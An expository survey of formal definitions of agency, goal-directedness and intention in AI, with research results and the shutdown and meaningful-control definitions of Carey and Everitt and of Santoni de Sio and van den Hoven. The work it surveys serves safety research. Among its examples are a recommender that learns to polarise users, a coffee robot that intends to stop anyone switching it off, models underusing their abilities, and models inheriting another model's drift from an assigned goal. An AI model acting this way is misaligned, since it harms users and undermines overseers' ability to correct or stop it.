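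Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. It gets a utility of 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The best prediction is that it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to β = log 2. Using natural logarithms, this prediction scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50,

while random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because it is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is.

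MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure stays the same if we rescale the utilities, and that it is zero for anything the system cannot influence. If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables, try different utility functions over them and take the highest score. If the system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for anything next week. So an observer can sometimes find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week.

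They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a program tries to get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. In the first experiment, they made some of the program's moves random. With 10% random moves, the program scored 2.4 when measured against the actual reward and 26.1 against the best-fitting goal they could find. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 70% both were close to zero.

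In the second experiment, the program acted optimally but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well on an easy task, which makes doing well weaker evidence that the program is pursuing that reward. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior fit the goal of reaching only those squares.

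The results also show some limits. In the first row, the best-fitting goal scored lower than the actual reward, although the search was supposed to find the highest-scoring goal. MacDermott and colleagues explain that their search can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 when 10% of the moves became random is surprisingly steep. A likely reason is that serious mistakes should be rare under the formula, but random moves are as common at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else.

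### Which variables are mechanisms?

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test in *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In the example of the mouse that can see the cheese, the test's algorithms find an agent if we draw the cheese's position as a mechanism that affects the mouse's rule, but not if we draw it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The two drawings represent essentially the same causal facts, and MEG gives them the same score.

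Kenton and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that we think of a mechanism as whatever stays the same across all the trials a system learns from. Someone must then decide what counts as a trial, and for a language model that decision can determine whether it counts as an agent.

Suppose a language model with fixed weights controls the delivery robot, and an engineer sends it the message "the steering is now reversed". The model starts to signal right to go left. If each turn at a junction counts as a trial, the model has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, but if the whole conversation is one trial, the message is another observation and the model is following the same fixed rule as before. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action now has different effects. By the same reasoning,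 a language model that responds appropriately to being told this should also count, even if its weights never change.

MEG also has a problem with changed circumstances, because it measures behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Suppose the rock that blocks the pipe could have been large or small, and we treat its size as a decision. The rock is always the right size for this pipe, so it scores 0.69 for reducing the flow, which is the maximum and the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. If half the pipes in which people put the rock are too wide for it, it is the right size only half the time and its score falls to 0. A thermostat also gets the maximum score while it controls a heater, but scores 0 if half the rooms have a cooler instead.

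To address this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the results of interventions, but they leave that for future work. The combination looks promising because the interventions would rule out accidental success, as they do in *Discovering Agents*, and the result would still be a matter of degree.

The score also depends on which variables we choose for the goal. Every deterministic system has the maximum score for its own actions, because we can always define a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs. We have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or whether a reader changes her mind. If we choose the wrong variables, a system may score low even though it is pursuing a goal.

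### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce surprise. In perception, a creature changes its beliefs to fit the world. In action, it changes the world to fit what it wants to observe. Levine explains that a goal can then be a probability distribution g over observations. A creature whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. It prefers policies with a low *expected free energy*:

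F(policy) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x), summed over time.

The first term is how surprising the creature's future observations x would be if g were true. The second is how much information those observations would give it about the hidden state z of the world. Minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility with log g as the utility. The theory adds a direct preference for information, which an ordinary expected-utility agent values only as a means to its goals.

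Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use this theory to propose three criteria for agency in AI systems:

- **Intentionality:** the system bases its actions on its own beliefs, desires or plans.
- **Rationality:** its decisions follow from its understanding of the world.
- **Explainability:** an observer can trace its actions to its mental states and its understanding of the world.

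Programs built on active inference meet all three by design, because they explicitly represent their beliefs and preferences as probabilities and use a formula to turn these into actions.

Wilson and colleagues measure degrees of agency using Klyubin and colleagues' measure of empowerment. Their example is a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The program can go left, go right or look at a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it stays there.

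At the start, the agent doesn't know which side has the cheese, so going left and going right lead to the same expected observations. In effect it has two options, which gives it log2 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes left or right immediately, every later action has the same result and its empowerment falls to 0. If it looks at the cue first, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three levels intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

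Like the robot that reads the road crew's sign, the program gains control by gathering information. But its empowerment is not a convincing measure of its agency, because the program, its goal and its way of deciding are the same in all three cases, and only its situation differs. A competent adult in a locked room has little empowerment but is still an agent. Wilson and colleagues also note that in a standard version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

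The third criterion also has an odd consequence. If two robots make the same decisions for the same reasons, but one is a neural network that nobody can interpret, that robot might count as less of an agent than the other until researchers develop better tools for interpreting it.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from the premise that the fundamental goal of living things is to maintain their own existence. On this view, a creature minimises surprise in order to avoid death. This would exclude a thermostat, which does nothing to keep itself going. A delivery robot that drives to its charger does a little to maintain itself. But a machine could pursue a goal skilfully without protecting itself, as when a guided missile destroys itself by hitting its target.

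### Three hard cases

The table applies the tests to a rock, a thermostat and a language model whose weights no longer change. Some verdicts are the researchers' own, such as those of Kenton and colleagues on the rock and the thermostat. Others, including most of those on the language model, are what the definitions seem to imply.

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal explain the behaviour better than a rule does? | Device when it falls, but may pass if it happens to block a pipe | Borderline | Agent if some goal predicts what it does more simply than a mechanical description |
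| McGregor and colleagues: is there a permissible interpretation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | No, but yes together with its design process | Its training process would; the model itself might if someone told it |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict its decisions? | Perfectly in one pipe, no better than chance across varied pipes | Perfectly with a heater, no better than chance if half the rooms have coolers | Depends on the variables; uninformative for its own text |
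| Wilson and colleagues: can we trace its actions to beliefs and desires? | No | Doubtful, because its setting resembles a desire but it has little understanding of the world | Only as far as researchers can identify its beliefs and desires |

The rock is the easiest case, yet two of the tests can still give the wrong result for it. They cover only one set of circumstances, so a system can pass when its behaviour fits a goal by chance. An engineer who wants to know whether a system has a goal should therefore change the effects of its actions and see what it does, whichever formula she then uses.

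*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we cannot distinguish an agent from something that mimics one. The paper proposes to start instead from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. This problem is most serious for language models, which learn from text written by people and can describe goals that they may not have.

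Interventions answer part of this objection. A model that only repeats what people say about their goals is unlikely to find a new way to the same result each time an engineer blocks the old one. But a large enough lookup table could pass any such test, just as a lookup table can play perfect noughts and crosses. Whether the system works out its responses or looks them up might matter a great deal to someone deciding if it deserves blame, but it matters less to someone who has to stop the system, because the table would get around obstacles just as reliably.

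## How are the definitions used in designing agents?

Most tests for agency need a system that already runs, but causal models can help a designer check before training whether her objective will reward harmful behaviour. Once she has a system to examine, she can use definitions of intention, goal-directedness and control to find out what it is doing and who is responsible for it.

### Incentives in a diagram

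*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) analyses objectives with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is the graph of a structural causal model, with squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its utilities and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding, and every other arrow means direct causation. A decision has no equation until someone supplies a policy. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

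The main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests and don't want it to polarise her so that she clicks more predictably.

Suppose that balanced posts leave her opinions moderate, that provocative posts make them extreme, and that she clicks this many times on average:

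| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 5 | 4 |
| Provocative posts | 4 | 8 |

Balanced posts get 5 clicks and provocative posts get 8, so the optimal policy is to show provocative posts. To see whether the change in her opinions matters to this result, we keep the provocative posts but give her the opinions she would have had after balanced ones. The clicks fall from 8 to 4. The system therefore has an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions. In general, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision d for which

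E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. Even with such a path, the incentive exists for some numbers but not for others. For example, it would disappear if people with extreme opinions clicked exactly as often as people with moderate ones. Without a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. The user's opinions before she opens the app also affect her clicks, but no path leads to them from the posts, so the system has no incentive to control them.

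*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) applies this analysis to media recommendation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the paper's simulation, in which a recommender learned by trial and error to polarise users with its early recommendations. Its later recommendations catered to the polarised users and succeeded more consistently.

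The same diagrams can show which facts a decision will respond to. For example, a university might train a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grades, but gender affects neither. An optimal predictor has a reason to use the school, so a change in an applicant's race could change the prediction, but it has no reason to use gender. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to respond to race a *response incentive* on race, and the university can remove it by withholding the name of the school. In contrast, a designer wants a system to have an incentive to respond when someone presses its shutdown button.

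### Redesigning the recommender

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to change the user's opinions by changing the system's objective. The system now gets its utility from the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences, so changing her opinions no longer affects that utility. In the example, the model predicts 5 clicks for balanced posts and 4 for provocative ones, so the system shows balanced posts.

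The redesigned system could still change a user's opinions as a side effect. If a user with moderate opinions clicked six times on provocative posts, the system would show her such posts and polarise her, although it would gain nothing from polarising her. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects.

The user model also has to predict what the original user would click. If engineers train it on data from people whom earlier recommendations have influenced, its predictions will reflect that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually.

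Kenton and colleagues doubt that the redesign is safe because, on one plausible interpretation, their method for finding agents produces a different diagram from the one the designers drew. They conclude that designers can trust this kind of analysis only if no mechanism variable except the agent's decision rule responds to another mechanism. A user model that engineers keep retraining on people's behaviour would break this condition.

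The analysis also assumes that the system is optimal for the objective in the diagram. A badly trained recommender might never learn that polarising users would advance its objective. One that has learned some other goal could try to influence variables even where the analysis found no incentive to do so. A designer cannot use the diagram to compare the strength of two incentives, and has to know the causal relationships before drawing it.

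A designer compares what would follow from each policy the system might have. She can do this without taking a position on free will, and the policy the system ends up with can be completely deterministic.

### What an agent intends

Incentives depend on the objective and the environment, so we need a definition of intention to explain why a particular agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

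In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance is worth 100 to him and setting the fire costs him 10, burning the garage gives him 90 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone and get 100, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still do better to burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

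The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway.

Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 60. Helping people is worth 50 to her, the tax deduction 40, and looking generous 30, so giving is worth 120 − 60 = 60 overall. If one of these benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth at most 50, and she would still give. If any two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth at least 70. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make the alternative as good, and count every outcome in such a set as intended. Alice intends all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter,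 which she also gets and doesn't care about. (By the same reasoning, a benefit too small to tip the balance in any combination is not intended, even if she is glad of it.)

In the formal version, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π],

and no smaller set satisfies this. The outcomes may be held fixed in some circumstances and not in others, and this set of circumstances must also be as small as possible. Suppose a video recommender maximises watching time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender intends her to watch when its choice of video keeps her watching. It does not intend her to "watch" while asleep, because that would have happened whatever it showed.

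An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) gives the wrong answer in this case. Under their definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no possible outcome is better for it. The best possible result for the recommender is a sleeping user who leaves the app on all night, so this is the only kind of watching it intends. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because, as they prove, an agent's decision is always, in the agent's own model of the world, an actual cause of what the agent intends.

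That model can be wrong. In a standard example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't believe the pedestrian is his uncle, so he doesn't intend this death.

Ward and colleagues also prove that the path criterion for instrumental control incentives applies to intention. If a diagram describes an agent correctly and a designer finds no path in it from the decision through an outcome to a utility, the agent cannot intend that outcome. The definition of intention requires other policies that the agent "could have followed instead", but the person applying it supplies these, and every policy can be deterministic. Applying the definition therefore doesn't require a position on free will, although a court deciding whether to punish Bob would need to consider more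 than his intention.

### Testing for intentions

Researchers usually don't know a trained system's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that depends only on behaviour. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system would behave optimally after any intervention and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better.

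They first apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In one experiment, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behaviour, so getting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for running right. A program trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour when the coin was guaranteed, so it intended to get the coin.

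For language models, Ward and colleagues "guarantee" an outcome by adding it to the prompt, and count a reply as changed if its meaning changes. They tried this with GPT-4:

- A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it advises the aspirin. By the definition, it intended him to get help.
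- Told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hints at a yellow fruit. It stops if the user has already mentioned a banana but continues if he has mentioned an apple, so it intended "banana" and not "apple".
- Told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steers him toward "monkey", then moves on.

In a fourth case, a user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it does. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. This is a problem for the definition because, naively applied, it implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until he named the explosive. Or perhaps it recognised this from the start, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

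The other cases have the same problem, because a sentence added to a prompt conveys information as well as guaranteeing an outcome. The examples also use single conversations, and Ward and colleagues don't report how often the replies changed. An engineer could get better evidence by guaranteeing the same outcome in many different wordings and comparing the results with those from sentences that add similar information without guaranteeing the outcome.

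### Does a language model use its abilities?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random).

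Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model could reach 18 cm given how well it can measure, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that measures badly still scores 1 if it reaches the height that its measuring skill allows.

The researchers ran eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. In one task, a model built the tallest possible two-block tower. Each measurement was off by about 10%, but the model could repeat it any number of times. In another, it divided blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task added building the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last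 task combined all of these. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers also tested it on the separate steps and simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each step as well as it had separately.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score depends partly on the model and not just on the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

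The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves, so long conversations were not the main cause of their worse results on the whole task. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because it may be pursuing other ones. For example, developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

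In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that comparing a system with an optimal one doesn't work when the goal is out of reach. A mouse that can't get to any cheese may as well wander at random, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it is looking for cheese. In the formula above, the best possible result would then equal the random one, and the score would be zero divided by zero.

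### Goals and beliefs inside the network

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

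The model had more trouble with keys. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth collecting.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of the agreement may be luck, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. Changing the model's activity at a single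 layer didn't reliably change its moves, so the researchers couldn't show that the model used the map to choose them.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger causal evidence. They define a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, can be carried out by different means, and lasts while the action is under way. They tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model for programming, on 253 tasks of two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its long words.

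Researchers found 122 attention heads whose output represented the next step. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. From their output, the researchers could describe the step correctly about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time a few symbols before the step began. When they transplanted the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time, although the code was different.

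The goal also lasts, apparently because the model keeps working it out again. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code so far and pursues what remains. When they changed what the 122 heads read partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. The model doesn't depend on these heads alone, since it did almost as well when the researchers blocked them from reading the task. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Models of this size also don't reliably keep to a goal when something gets in the way, which is the ability that matters most to someone trying to stop them.

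### Keeping to a goal

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to a goal under pressure. A model manages a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages urging it to cut emissions instead. If the model has invested the whole budget, its "drift" is the share invested in stocks that don't serve the assigned goal.

Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted noticeably from its assigned goal. When the other models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, though neither had drifted by itself. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Every takeover continued the same transcript, so other transcripts might give different results.

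How often a model followed the system's instructions did not reliably predict whether it would drift. When those instructions contradicted a user's message, Qwen3-235B followed them more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was one of the models that inherited the drift. A designer who plans to have one model continue another's work should therefore test that situation directly.

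Models can also choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a task in which people decide for themselves what to learn. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. If people let a model choose their goals, those goals may therefore be less varied than the ones people would choose themselves.

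Researchers can run all of these evaluations without taking a position on free will. They vary the circumstances and compare what the model does, which works equally well with a deterministic program.

### Meaningful human control

Even if a designer knows what a system is aiming at, people need to stay in control of it. In debates about autonomous weapons, many people have demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which has two conditions:

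- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Both conditions come from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which requires that the mechanism behind an action respond to reasons and be the agent's own. Here the mechanism is in the machine, but it must respond to people's reasons, and people are responsible for what it does.

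Suppose an operator in a control room can stop the delivery robot with a button, but the video reaches her ten seconds late. She is "in the loop", but the robot fails the tracking condition if it drives on when a pedestrian is lying on the bridge. A robot that stops for the pedestrian without asking anyone does better, because it responds to a reason that its designers and operators care about. Engineers can test this the same way they test whether the robot's planner responds to reasons.

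Tracing depends on what people know. If the manufacturer warns the operator that the camera can miss people lying down, and she sends the robot over the bridge anyway, the result traces back to her. If the only engineer who understood the camera has left and the operator has never heard of the problem, there may be nobody who meets the condition, even if the robot never has an accident.

Neither condition specifies how much responsiveness or understanding is enough. People's reasons can also conflict, as when the company wants fast deliveries and the operator wants the robot to keep well clear of pedestrians. Someone then has to decide whose reasons the robot should track.

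Neither condition requires the robot to have free will. The tracing condition assumes that people can be responsible for what they do, which compatibilists and libertarians can both accept. Even a sceptic about free will could use both conditions as requirements for safe design.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), use causal models to define a user's control over whether a system shuts down. In their setting, the system acts, the user may ask it to shut down, and it then shuts down or continues. They consider three properties:

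- **Shutdown instructability:** the system obeys requests to shut down, it leaves the user able and willing to make one whenever continuing would harm her, and shutting down is itself safe for her.
- **Shutdown alignment:** the system shuts down whenever continuing would harm the user, whether or not she asks.
- **Non-obstruction:** for every goal in some range that the user might have, she does at least as well as she would if the system shut down.

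These definitions compare what happens under different policies and requests, so they don't depend on a position on free will either.

### Functional free will

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela applies List's three conditions to two agents built on language models and concludes that both have "functional free will". One is Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It proposes tasks for itself, writes code to carry them out and saves the code that works. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary military drone that has the abilities of present-day drones and uses a language model to decide how to carry out its missions. Martela argues that we can understand and predict such agents only by treating them as having goals, alternatives and control over what they do.

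List broadly agrees with this approach, but he worries that the name "functional free will", which Martela contrasts with "physical" free will, makes it sound like a lesser version. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for it to fall short of. He also aims to show how people could decide whether an AI system has free will, but he doesn't claim that any current system does.

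Voyager is a better candidate than a robot that maximises expected utility. A description of Voyager's goals and beliefs would probably leave out details that help determine which task it proposes next, such as the exact wording of its notes, so more than one task could be agentially possible for it. Researchers could test its causal control by replacing one goal with another and seeing whether its actions change to match. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something similar by transplanting a step from one program into another.

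Some philosophers object that these systems act only when a person prompts them. Sven Nyholm argues that we should regard such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, rather than acting on their own. List replies that a system may exercise free will while carrying out a task and be inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He adds that a drone which watched a coastline for months and responded to unforeseen threats would show a good deal of initiative.

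Martela's conclusion depends on compatibilism, because a libertarian would say that Voyager's future may not be open even if we need to describe Voyager as having alternatives. Even for a compatibilist, the conclusion would not settle who is responsible for what the drone does. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think about right and wrong, so a commander could not escape responsibility for an attack merely by showing that the drone chose its target freely.

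## Can agency be captured in a formal definition at all?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. The field has a standard mathematical model of the program's environment, which specifies its possible states, how actions change them and what rewards follow, but it has no such model of the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that a popular learning algorithm is only one example of how an agent might work, and calls for researchers to develop a general model. Some critics doubt that any formal definition of agency can succeed, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on who is describing it, that living agents have no fixed list of options, or that choice makes sense only from the point of view of the chooser and the people around her.

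### Four decisions for an observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency is always relative to a frame. It starts from an account, largely due to Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions to pursue them. The paper argues that an observer has to make a separate decision about each of these properties.

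- **Boundary:** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick could be part of what she acts and perceives with, or just another object. Similarly, if a learning program processes camera images with a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers. Nan Jiang showed that this choice can change which policy is optimal.
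- **Source of action:** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the fall starts with the ball and its operator. When a bird flaps its wings, the movement seems to start in the bird. To make this difference precise, an observer needs a causal model, and *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the model contains.
- **Goal:** Anything with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.
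- **Adaptation:** Suppose the delivery robot always turns left when the gate is open and right when it is shut. We could say that it adapts to the gate, or that it follows one fixed rule and never adapts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

A frame consists of all four decisions. Abel and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary, but they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved that agency depends on the frame.

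Abel and colleagues' examples show that "is this thermostat an agent?" is an incomplete question, but not that all answers are equally good. They claim only that several boundaries or sets of variables are often *plausible*, which implies that other choices would be worse. They also suggest that observers could choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain behaviour.

### Two Martians at a meeting

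McCarthy and Hayes faced the same problem in 1969, because what a part of a system "can" do, in their sense, depends on how someone divides the system into parts. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One Martian sees a group of people. The other treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another. (A creature that perceived matter as a sum of waves might divide the room differently again.)

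The first Martian could argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. The argument will be especially convincing when the meeting ends, because the heads will then stop interacting with each other but keep interacting with their bodies.

McCarthy and Hayes support this with a counting argument. We can arrange the states of an automaton with no inputs in a grid, then treat the row as the state of one part and the column as the state of another. Any automaton can be described this way, but usually each part has to receive almost complete information about the other at every step. The division is informative only if the parts need to exchange only a few different signals.

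They thought the exact count was not worth working out, but a rough limit is easy to find. In an automaton with 100 states, each state can lead to any of the 100, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible automata. We want to know how many of them divide into two parts with ten states each, where each part sends only one of two signals at a time.

- Each part's next state depends on its present state and the signal it receives, which makes 20 cases with ten possibilities each. It also sends one of two signals from each of its ten states. There are therefore 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ designs for each part, or about 10⁴⁶ designs for the pair.
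- There are about 3.5 × 10¹⁴⁴ essentially different ways to arrange 100 states in a ten-by-ten grid.

Multiplying these gives at most about 4 × 10¹⁹⁰ automata, which is fewer than one in a billion. McCarthy and Hayes reason that if so few automata have even one simple division, those with a second, really different one must be very unusual. They conclude that our ordinary division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

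This conclusion is too strong, because the count applies to automata picked at random. An automaton with one simple division may well have others. For example, three loosely connected parts can be split into two groups in three ways. People consist of organs and belong to companies, so the world seems to have good divisions at several levels. But the argument still gives an objective reason to reject most groupings, including the second Martian's.

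By the same reasoning, the second Martian's grouping is better for some machines. Suppose one central computer plans the routes of a thousand delivery robots, and its planning processes exchange far more data with each other than with any robot. It would then be better to group all the "heads" together. The better grouping depends on how the machines work, not on who is watching them.

### Evidence that something is an agent

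List also denies that whether something is an agent depends on the observer. Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything that people can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. List treats such success only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. His position fits his view that we should believe in whatever our best theories need.

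McCarthy and Hayes make a related point about belief. It is easy to invent a definition under which a machine believes some particular sentence. They say it would be remarkable if, under a single definition, the machine had consistent beliefs, drew conclusions from them, gained true beliefs by observation and acted on what it believed. This would entitle us, they say, to regard the definition as reasonable.

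People may need beliefs and goals in their explanations only because they cannot follow every electron, which is a good objection to relying on convenience alone. But even a being that could follow every electron would have to consider what the machine would do in similar circumstances to learn which differences mattered to its behaviour.

### Classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective and not of a system. They propose a condition that they think any agent must meet, whoever is observing it. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it turns its input I into its response R.

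- **Class I** systems have no memory. The response is R(t) = α(t) × I(t) plus noise, and the factor α(t) does not depend on the input.
- **Class II** systems have memory but follow a fixed rule T, so R(t) = T[I(t)] plus noise.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule in light of their earlier responses: T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t)).

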